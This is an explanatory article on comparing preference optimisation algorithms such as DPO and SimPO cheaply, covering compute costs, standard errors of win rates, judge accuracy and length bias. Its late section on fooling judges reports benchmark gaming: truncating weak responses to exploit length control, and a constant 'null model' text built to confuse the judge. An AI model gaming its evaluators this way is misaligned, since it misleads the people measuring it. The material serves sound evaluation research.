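# Comparing preference optimisation algorithms on a small budget: proxies, noise and hyperparameters

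## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison costs

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model. The model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection, then learns to imitate good example responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference optimisation usually comes next and trains the model on comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model judged better. Much of the appeal is that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

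An algorithm for this stage is mostly a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model fits the comparisons. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Researchers have proposed dozens of these algorithms, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) puts 51 training algorithms into a single code base. Papers that introduce a new algorithm tend to report that it beats Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard baseline. Testing such a claim at the size of a commercial model costs more than most research groups can spend, so they run a cheaper experiment, the proxy, and hope its result holds in the expensive setting they care about, the target.

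### From comparisons to a loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_w$ for the response marked as better (the winner) and $y_l$ for the other (the loser). Suppose that every response has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking from paired contests, turns two rewards into the probability that a judge picks the first response:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

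Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, estimates the rewards explicitly. Researchers take the SFT model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and train this reward model to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. They then train the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

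$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the hyperparameter $\beta$ (a setting chosen before training) controls the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift into text that the reward model scores highly but readers don't want.

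Reinforcement learning optimises this objective by having the model generate responses, scoring them with the reward model, and making high-scoring responses more likely. This takes a lot of memory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that must be in memory at once: the one being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect.

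DPO pursues the same objective with neither a reward model nor any generation during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result, that the best possible model under the penalised objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can compute. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. To write down what remains, let $\rho(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, which measures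 how much likelier the response is under the model in training than under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response. The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

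At $\beta = 0.1$, the model's confidence in a pair reaches 73% once the winner-to-loser probability ratio has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, over the reference model. This factor is less extreme than it looks because it accumulates over all the tokens (word fragments) in a response. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger shift for the same confidence and so lets the model move further from the reference model.

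DPO and reinforcement learning can produce different results even though they share an objective. DPO is usually offline, meaning that it trains on preference pairs fixed before training starts, often written by other models. Reinforcement learning is online, so it learns from responses the model generates during training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this difference as the leading explanation for why online methods often perform slightly better.

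### What the variants change

Let $h$ stand for the difference of the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. This keeps falling however large $h$ becomes. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives $h$ a fixed target instead, set by a hyperparameter $\tau$, and penalises overshooting as much as falling short:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

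SimPO drops the reference model. In place of the log-ratio it uses the average log-probability per token, $a(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,|y|$, with $|y|$ for the length of the response, and it adds a margin $\gamma$ by which the winner has to lead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue for this change in *SimPO* on the grounds that no reference model is present when a finished model generates text. They found that after DPO training, the winning response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. In SimPO, $\beta$ multiplies an average over tokens, whereas in DPO it multiplies a sum, so a SimPO $\beta$ of 2 and a DPO $\beta$ of 0.1 are not directly comparable.

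ORPO merges preference optimisation with SFT. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the response's probability per token (the geometric mean), and let the odds be $\bar p/(1-\bar p)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the winning response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison term relative to it. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced the method, argues that using odds is more stable than using plain probabilities, because a probability ratio would push the losing response down too hard in a model that has not yet adapted to the task.

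Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses marked good or bad, rather than on pairs. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for preference optimisation, and it clips each update to limit how much the model changes in one step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops PPO's critic and instead generates several responses to each prompt, scoring each against the group's average.

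### One comparison, from data to win rate

Meng and colleagues ran a comparison whose recipe later papers still copy. One part of it compares DPO with SimPO on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters (8B).

They used two starting models. In the Base setup, they trained the raw Llama-3-8B with one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT on UltraChat-200k, a public set of dialogues. In the Instruct setup, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, whose full training recipe is not public.

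The preference data also differed. The Base setup used the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the Instruct setup, Meng and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had the starting model write five new responses to each. A small ranking model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the pair.

After preliminary trials, they fixed the batch size at 128 and trained every algorithm for one epoch. They searched the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for each algorithm over four values between 3e-7 and 1e-6. They also tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. Trying every combination would mean 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, so SimPO, the new method, had up to four times as many chances at a good score. The random seed also varies between runs and determines things like the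 order of the training examples. The main results table gives one score per algorithm and setup, so a reader cannot tell what score a different seed would have given.

Comparing the trained models also requires choosing how they generate responses to test prompts. Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 (higher values give more varied text), which they chose after trying five temperatures with DPO and then used for all methods. The prompts were the 805 in AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both supplied the opposing responses and acted as the judge. Meng and colleagues emphasised the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's response, adjusted by regression for the judge's bias towards longer text. DPO scored 18.2% and SimPO 22.0%.

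The 3.8-point gap depends on many decisions, several of which can move the score by more than that. Switching from the Base to the Instruct setup raised DPO's score from 18.2% to 40.3%. Changing the benchmark can hide the gap or change the ranking. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades responses to 80 questions from 1 to 10, the two algorithms scored 6.5 and 6.6 in the Base setup, and Meng and colleagues say such differences may be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts with no correction for length, a variant named CPO beat SimPO in one of the four setups, and CPO's responses were 50% longer on average. These figures fit Lambert's view that the algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

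The recipe is still in use. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) follows SimPO's recommended settings and keeps only the Instruct setup. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the models that Meng and colleagues released as baselines, which avoids training them, and uses GPT-4.1 as judge to limit cost. In that re-evaluation, DPO beat SimPO on three of the five scores for one of the two base models, though one of those leads was only 0.2 points. The published order changed there without any retraining.

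### What it costs

Three studies report their total compute in processor-hours (one processor running for one hour), from which a reader can work out a price. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, measured how sensitive DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO are to their hyperparameters. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, benchmarked 17 algorithms at Google. Li compared eight algorithms at up to four model sizes, and separately ran DPO and 19 of its variants at one size. The A100 and the newer H100 are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and the TPU is Google's own chip.

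| Study | Models | Total | Runs | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues | Phi-3 Medium (14B) | about 86,000 A100-hours | not stated | probably hundreds of hours |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | over 30,000 TPU-hours | over 3,500 | about 8.6 hours |
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 7B | about 235 H100-hours | about 240 | about 1 hour |

The top row is partly inferred. Ahrabian and colleagues had a cluster of 256 A100s, and 86,000 GPU-hours would occupy all of it for two weeks. Their grid has five settings for DPO, 24 for SimPO and six for length-normalised DPO, each at two lengths of training. That makes 70 combinations averaging roughly 1,230 GPU-hours, and each combination includes runs at several learning rates. The Google figure comes from simple division, but it can't be converted into GPU-hours because Spangher and colleagues withheld the details of their hardware.

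Li priced an H100-hour at 3 dollars, which brings the whole study to about 705 dollars and the average run to just under 3. The average misleads, though. A DPO run took 4 minutes at 0.5B, 20 minutes at 1.5B and about six hours at 7B, all on a single H100. The hundred runs of DPO and its variants at 1.5B used only 30 GPU-hours between them. Ten runs at 7B used 58, and nine online reinforcement learning runs on the smallest model used 54, since generating responses during training is slow. (The rows of Li's budget add up to about 161 hours of training, against a stated 176. The gap changes little.)

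None of the three estimates the compute needed for the ordinary comparison described on the previous pages, but timings from another paper allow a rough estimate. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 4 hours 20 minutes on four A100s, or about 17 GPU-hours. SimPO, which doesn't need a reference model, took about 13. The search ranges that Meng and colleagues list for their nine algorithms contain 244 settings. If each setting takes between 13 and 17 GPU-hours, a full search on one starting model would take about 3,100 to 4,200 A100-hours. Meng and colleagues had four setups. Repeating only the nine winning settings with a second seed would add just nine runs, so the search accounts for most of the compute.

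Evaluation is the other large expense, and it falls more slowly than training as models get smaller. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 11,849 H100-hours spent on DPO alone, on models from 0.6B to 14B, which would be about 35,500 dollars at Li's rate. Evaluation took 29% of those hours. On the study's main dataset, the 14B model used 2,809 hours for training and 614 for evaluation. The 0.6B model used 234 for training and 410 for evaluation, so shrinking the model without also reducing evaluation can make evaluation the larger expense.

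### Five ways to spend less

Li's total is more than 350 times smaller than that of Ahrabian and colleagues because Li economised in five places. Each saving relies on an assumption about the target.

Using a smaller model saves the most compute. In Li's study, a DPO run took about ninety times as long at 7B parameters as at 0.5B, even though Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model's own weights and trains small added matrices. Comparing algorithms on a small model assumes that their ranking stays the same as models grow, but in Li's results the ranking changed.

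Training on fewer examples or for fewer epochs also saves compute. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) lists 2.0 A100-hours for a run of DPO, SimPO or ORPO on 10,000 examples, and 3.8 for KTO on 20,000, so compute rises roughly in proportion to data. A researcher who shortens training assumes that the algorithm that leads early will also lead at the end, but learning curves can cross. A method that improves quickly may also be the first to over-optimise, with its responses getting worse while the loss still falls. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests its models after every epoch for this reason.

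A third way to save compute is to search fewer hyperparameters. Spangher and colleagues gave each algorithm the same small grid of 27 settings, with three values for each of three hyperparameters. Li used default values instead of searching for each variant. Either choice is fair only if the settings tried suit every algorithm about equally well. Li's table of settings lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues, who proposed SimPO, recommend 2.0 to 2.5. Li's SimPO scores therefore come from a version whose preference signal is about twenty times weaker than in the one they proposed.

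Judges vary widely in the money and compute they require. The paper on over-optimisation replaced a commercial judge with Llama-3-70B, run locally. Generating and judging an 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 responses then took about half an hour on one recent Nvidia GPU. Ahrabian and colleagues used a small reward model, and kept it after better ones had appeared because they had so many runs to score. Spangher and colleagues used a 7B model and put its accuracy at 70%. Using a smaller judge assumes that its mistakes affect all the algorithms equally, in which case they only make differences harder to detect. But a judge biased towards long answers will favour whichever algorithm produces longer ones, and adding test prompts will not remove that bias.

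The last way to stay within a small budget is to use a simpler task. Li trained and tested mainly on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where a program can check the final answer without a judge. Spangher and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts for two of their three experiments. The hope is that differences between the algorithms on the easy task will also appear on open-ended requests. Results for Li's 3B model show how that can fail. Before any preference training, it scored 10.7% when the program accepted only answers in the required format, and 62.9% when the program looked for the right number anywhere in the response. An algorithm could therefore raise the stricter score considerably by teaching the model where to put its answer.

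## How uncertain a single win rate is: test prompts and judges

The 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 are a sample of what people might ask a model. Another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different win rate, and the judge's mistakes also change the result. A short formula gives the size of the variation due to the choice of prompts, which is larger than some published gaps between preference optimisation algorithms.

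### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose that the judge awards 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and that the model would win on a share $p$ of all the prompts the test could have contained. On a random prompt the score lies $1-p$ above its average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

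Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 30% win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/805} = 0.016$, or 1.6 points. About 95% of the time, the measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, or 3.2 points here. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

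Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this kind of calculation by treating test questions as random draws from a large unseen population. AlpacaEval fits this assumption only loosely, because its developers picked the prompts to resemble what users typed into one web demo. The standard error therefore accounts for chance variation in which prompts were picked, but not for any difference between those users and others.

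Published standard errors are close to those the formula gives. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight offline algorithms and reports standard errors for their AlpacaEval 2 scores. For win rates between 18% and 26%, these errors are 1.2 to 1.3 points, while the formula gives 1.4 to 1.5. The published errors are probably smaller because AlpacaEval's judge returns a probability, such as 0.7, instead of a plain win or loss, and fractional scores vary less than ones and zeros with the same average. Miller notes that the simple formula overestimates the error in such cases and recommends using the observed variance of the scores, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$. A reader who has only the win rate and the number of prompts can still use the simple formula as a cautious estimate.

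### Two models on the same prompts

Comparing two algorithms requires the standard error of the difference between their win rates. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, the variances would add, and that standard error would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. Meng and colleagues published scores of 18.2% for DPO and 22.0% for SimPO. Treated as plain win rates, these have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.5 points, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the gap. The 3.8-point gap is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 conventionally required for statistical significance.

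That calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same prompts. Where the opponent wrote an excellent response, both models will probably lose. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt cancels this shared difficulty. With $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$ for the difference on prompt $i$, the paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

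where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts.

Suppose model A beats the opponent on 30% of 805 prompts and model B on 26%. If we treat these as separate tests, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points and isn't significant. Now suppose we compare the results prompt by prompt and find that both models win on 18% of prompts, only A wins on 12%, and only B wins on 8%. The difference $d$ is nonzero on 20% of prompts, its variance is $0.20 - 0.04^2 = 0.198$, and the paired standard error is 1.6 points, so the same gap is now 2.5 standard errors. Getting that precision without pairing would take about twice as many prompts.

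Few papers publish results for each prompt, so readers usually can't do this calculation. They can instead use a rule from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, the paired variance on most benchmarks was close to $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the gap between two models is roughly the standard error of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, as in the example above. Wang's worked examples are coding and mathematics tests with checkable answers, so applying the rule to win rates is an extrapolation. The rule may well be too cautious for two models trained from the same starting point, since they should agree more often than unrelated models.

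An experiment would detect a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors only half the time, so a researcher planning one needs a wider margin. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is the minimum detectable effect. On AlpacaEval 2, at win rates around 30%, this is about 4.5 points with pairing and 6.4 without.

Many published gaps are narrower than that. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8B Llama model on the tenth of the UltraFeedback prompts where preferences between possible responses varied most. The model won 37.0% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, which they call significantly higher than the best result from the full dataset, 36.5%. By Wang's rule, the standard error of that gap is about 1.7 points, more than three times the gap itself. The paper has better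 evidence for its claim from training on half of the prompts. The high-variance half beat a random half on the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 3.4 points.

The tables of Gorbatovski and colleagues contain similar near-ties. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO beat a version of ORPO on raw win rate (20.0% to 17.8%) but lost to it on length-controlled win rate (23.4% to 24.1%). The raw gap is just under 1.9 standard errors by Wang's rule. When the models summarised 500 Reddit posts, seven of the eight algorithms scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

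Gorbatovski and colleagues got more out of their data by testing families of algorithms. Four of the eight train on the difference between two responses, as DPO does. The other four push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first four scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the others 13.5% to 17.3%. There are 70 ways to split eight algorithms into two groups of four, and only one puts the four highest scores in the first group, so chance alone would produce this result with probability 1/70, or 0.014. (Each score is also the best of at least 24 hyperparameter settings, a separate source of error.)

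### Noise from prompts and noise from decoding

Some of the variance would remain even if the prompts never changed. Language models usually sample their responses at random, a step called decoding, so the same model may win on a prompt at the first attempt and lose at the second. The variance of a score on a random prompt splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prompt noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x)\big]}_{\text{decoding noise}}$$

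Generating $K$ responses to each prompt and averaging their scores divides the second part by $K$ and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, generating ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

How much averaging helps depends on whether prompt noise or decoding noise is larger. Wang measured both and found that decoding noise usually exceeds prompt noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that solve about half of the problems needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points. Using both reduces it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes most of the prompt noise and averaging then removes most of what is left.

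The gain can be even larger for models trained from the same starting point. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The standard error from prompts was about a sixth of the standard error from decoding. Averaging each run's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Comparisons of DPO with its variants also use models that start from the same SFT model. Extra responses therefore look like a good use of a small budget, although each one costs money to score with a commercial judge.

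Responses to the same prompt are correlated, so treating ten responses to each of 200 prompts as 2,000 independent trials underestimates the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The remedy is to average the results for each prompt, then compute the standard error across the 200 averages.

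Lowering the sampling temperature until the model gives the same response every time does not help either. Miller illustrates this with true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1. With ordinary sampling, prompt noise contributes a variance of 1/12 and decoding noise 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong on those where it was below. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now prompt noise, which averaging over several responses to the same prompt cannot reduce.

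A third mistake is to repeat an evaluation several times on the same prompts and report the spread as the error bar. That spread measures only decoding noise. Wang describes two models that each give the same answer every time they see a question, and that get 50 and 52 questions right out of 100. Repeating the test would show no spread, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

### Judges that err at random

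So far the judge's verdict has counted as the truth. Let $w$ now be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which the model's response really is better, and let the judge pick the better response with probability $a$. The judge records a win by being right about a real win or wrong about a real loss:

$$w_{\text{obs}} = aw + (1-a)(1-w) = 0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

A judge's random errors pull every win rate towards 50%. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a model's measured lead is 80% of its true lead, and if the judge is right 70% of the time, it is 40%.

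In the Google benchmark, Spangher and colleagues tested each trained model against the SFT model on 200 prompts. They chose this number from a calculation meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. But their judge is 70% accurate, so if an algorithm truly beats the SFT model on 60% of prompts, they should measure a win rate of about 54%. The standard error on 200 prompts is 3.5 points, which makes the chance of detecting that 4-point lead over 50% about 20%.

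| Judge's accuracy | A true 60% appears as | Prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 190 |
| 90% | 58% | about 300 |
| 80% | 56% | about 540 |
| 70% | 54% | about 1,200 |
| 60% | 52% | about 4,900 |

With a perfect judge, 200 prompts would have been enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, but with the judge that Spangher and colleagues had, they are enough to reliably detect only true win rates of about 75% or more.

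Ranking two algorithms is harder than showing that either beats the SFT model. Suppose their true win rates are 60% and 65%, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. With a perfect judge, it would take about 730 prompts to separate them with 80% power. A judge that is right 70% of the time shrinks the 5-point gap to 2 points. If its errors on the two models' responses are independent, it also lowers the correlation between the recorded scores from 0.5 to about 0.08, which removes most of the benefit of testing both models on the same prompts. The comparison then needs roughly 9,000 prompts, more than ten times the size of AlpacaEval.

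Commercial judges make such errors too. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, gave GPT-4o each pair of responses in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval's prompts and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. They suggest that in many of these cases the responses were too similar to separate or the judge was guessing. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two responses, so a judge's bias towards the first or second position becomes random error and favours neither model.

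The formula for $w_{\text{obs}}$ assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever model wrote the better response. Suppose it is right 75% of the time when model A wrote the better response and 65% of the time when model B did. Its overall accuracy on two equally good models is still 70%, but it will report that A wins 55% of the time. This false lead would usually be too small to distinguish from noise with 200 prompts, but it would look like a firm result with 5,000.

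### Judges that prefer longer responses

The best-documented bias in judges is a preference for longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. One GPT-4 version's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. With neither instruction, it was 50% by construction.

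Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression, which models the probability of a win as a function of several inputs. For a fixed opponent it can take the form

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\big(m + b\,\tanh(\Delta_x) + c\,q_x\big)$$

Here $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the model's response and the opponent's, measured in standard deviations, and $q_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$. Each model has three fitted parameters: its general strength $m$, the effect $b$ of length, and the effect $c$ of prompt difficulty. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so beyond some point extra length adds little. The difficulties $q_x$ come from an earlier fit across all the models on the leaderboard and stay fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

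To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the fitted probabilities over the prompts:

$$\frac{100}{n}\sum_x \sigma(m + c\,q_x)$$

The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as the opponent's.

The correction changed the leaderboard. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short responses rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while two open models trained with DPO and KTO fell by 4.9 and 3.5 points. Dubois and colleagues say this fits with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer responses. The corrected scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the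 improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Some of the sensitivity remains under length control. The same older GPT-4 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed instruction than with the concise one, and Claude 2.1 gained as much. Part of this gain may be deserved, because a shortened response can leave out something useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, draws a related distinction between the part of a win rate that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and the part that reflects how much information the response contains. The AlpacaEval regression adjusts only for length, so it cannot separate padding from content.

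Length is also only one of several features that affect a judge's choices. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 judge with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large, the five models they tested kept their order, but one model's win rate was 20.5% under one judge and 34.3% under another. Win rates from different judges are therefore not comparable. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a preference optimisation algorithm may score higher only because it reproduces GPT-4's preferences more closely.

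### The puzzling error bars on length-controlled scores

Length-controlled win rates often have very small standard errors. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tables, the raw win rates of the preference-trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models have standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.3 points. The length-controlled win rates have standard errors of about 0.8 points for Llama and 0.06 to 0.15 points for Mistral. All of these win rates use the same 805 prompts.

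An error of 0.06 points cannot be the uncertainty of a win rate near 25%, because by the simple formula that precision would take about half a million prompts. Dubois and colleagues give no formula for the standard error, but their scoring method suggests an explanation. The length-controlled win rate is an average of fitted probabilities. If the software divides the standard deviation of those probabilities across prompts by $\sqrt{805}$, the result measures how much the regression's predictions vary between prompts. For a model whose fitted $c$ is close to zero, the regression predicts nearly the same probability for every prompt, so the reported error is tiny. The 0.06 would correspond to predictions with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the 0.8 to a standard deviation of 23.

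Such a figure leaves out the uncertainty in $m$, the model's strength, which the regression estimates from the same 805 noisy verdicts. The bootstrap is a sounder method. It draws 805 prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refits the regression and records the score. The spread of the scores over many repetitions estimates the standard error. To compare two algorithms, a researcher would use the same draw of prompts for both and record the difference between their scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but appropriate for complicated estimators, and a regression-adjusted score is one of these. Where a paper gives only the small printed errors, it is safer to use the standard error of the raw win rate.

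### Responses written to fool the judge

The regression also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak responses to a few characters and leave the strong ones alone. The regression would attribute the losses to the short length and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. To counter this, they added a penalty on large values of $b$, which lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

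Later in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a "null model", which returned the same text for every prompt, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. They had designed the text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a text, and anyone who reads a few of the responses would notice it. A milder and more realistic danger when comparing algorithms is that one drifts further than another towards a style that the judge overrates.

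### What cheap judges cost and how well they rank models

Researchers usually check an automatic benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with that of human voters. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported that a run of Arena-Hard cost 25 dollars and agreed with the Arena 89.1% of the time. Such figures depend heavily on whether they account for uncertainty. In the same report, MT-Bench's agreement with the Arena was 91.3% by rank correlation but 22.6% when the calculation included 95% confidence intervals.

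In 2025, Liu and colleagues repeated the check on 23 models, using an Arena ranking that adjusts for style. The costs below are what a developer pays a commercial provider to evaluate one model.

| Test | How it scores a model | Cost (dollars) | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 10 | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 10 | 0.746 |
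| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 20 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard prompts, simpler judging instructions | GPT-4o as judge | 2 | 0.911 |
| MixEval | Mostly comparison with known answers | 0.10 | 0.816 |
| AlignEval | Agreement with Claude's verdicts on stored pairs | 0 | 0.885 |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the response follows instructions | 0 | 0.919 |

The length-controlled score had a correlation of 0.98 at its release but only 0.746 here, slightly lower than the raw score's. Liu and colleagues found lower correlations than the original papers for every benchmark they checked, and suggest that newer, stronger models are harder to rank. Chance also affects these correlations. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.9, which is too wide to rank the tests from this table. Chatbot Arena is itself an imperfect standard, and Liu and colleagues mention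 its opaque data collection and possible biases.

The 2-dollar judge is the most useful entry for a small budget. It did as well as the 20-dollar one on the same prompts, and the saving could pay for more prompts or more responses to each. If errors are random, the number of prompts required is proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy. For the same judging budget, a judge at a tenth of the price is therefore at least as informative as a 90% accurate one if its own accuracy is at least 63%. This holds only if the cheaper judge has no stronger bias towards one algorithm's style.

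None of these correlations was measured on models as similar as those that a comparison of algorithms produces, such as DPO and SimPO versions of one Llama model. The 23 models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to models with 2 billion parameters, and differences that large are easy to see. IFEval had the highest correlation in the table, although it only checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, many of them about format.

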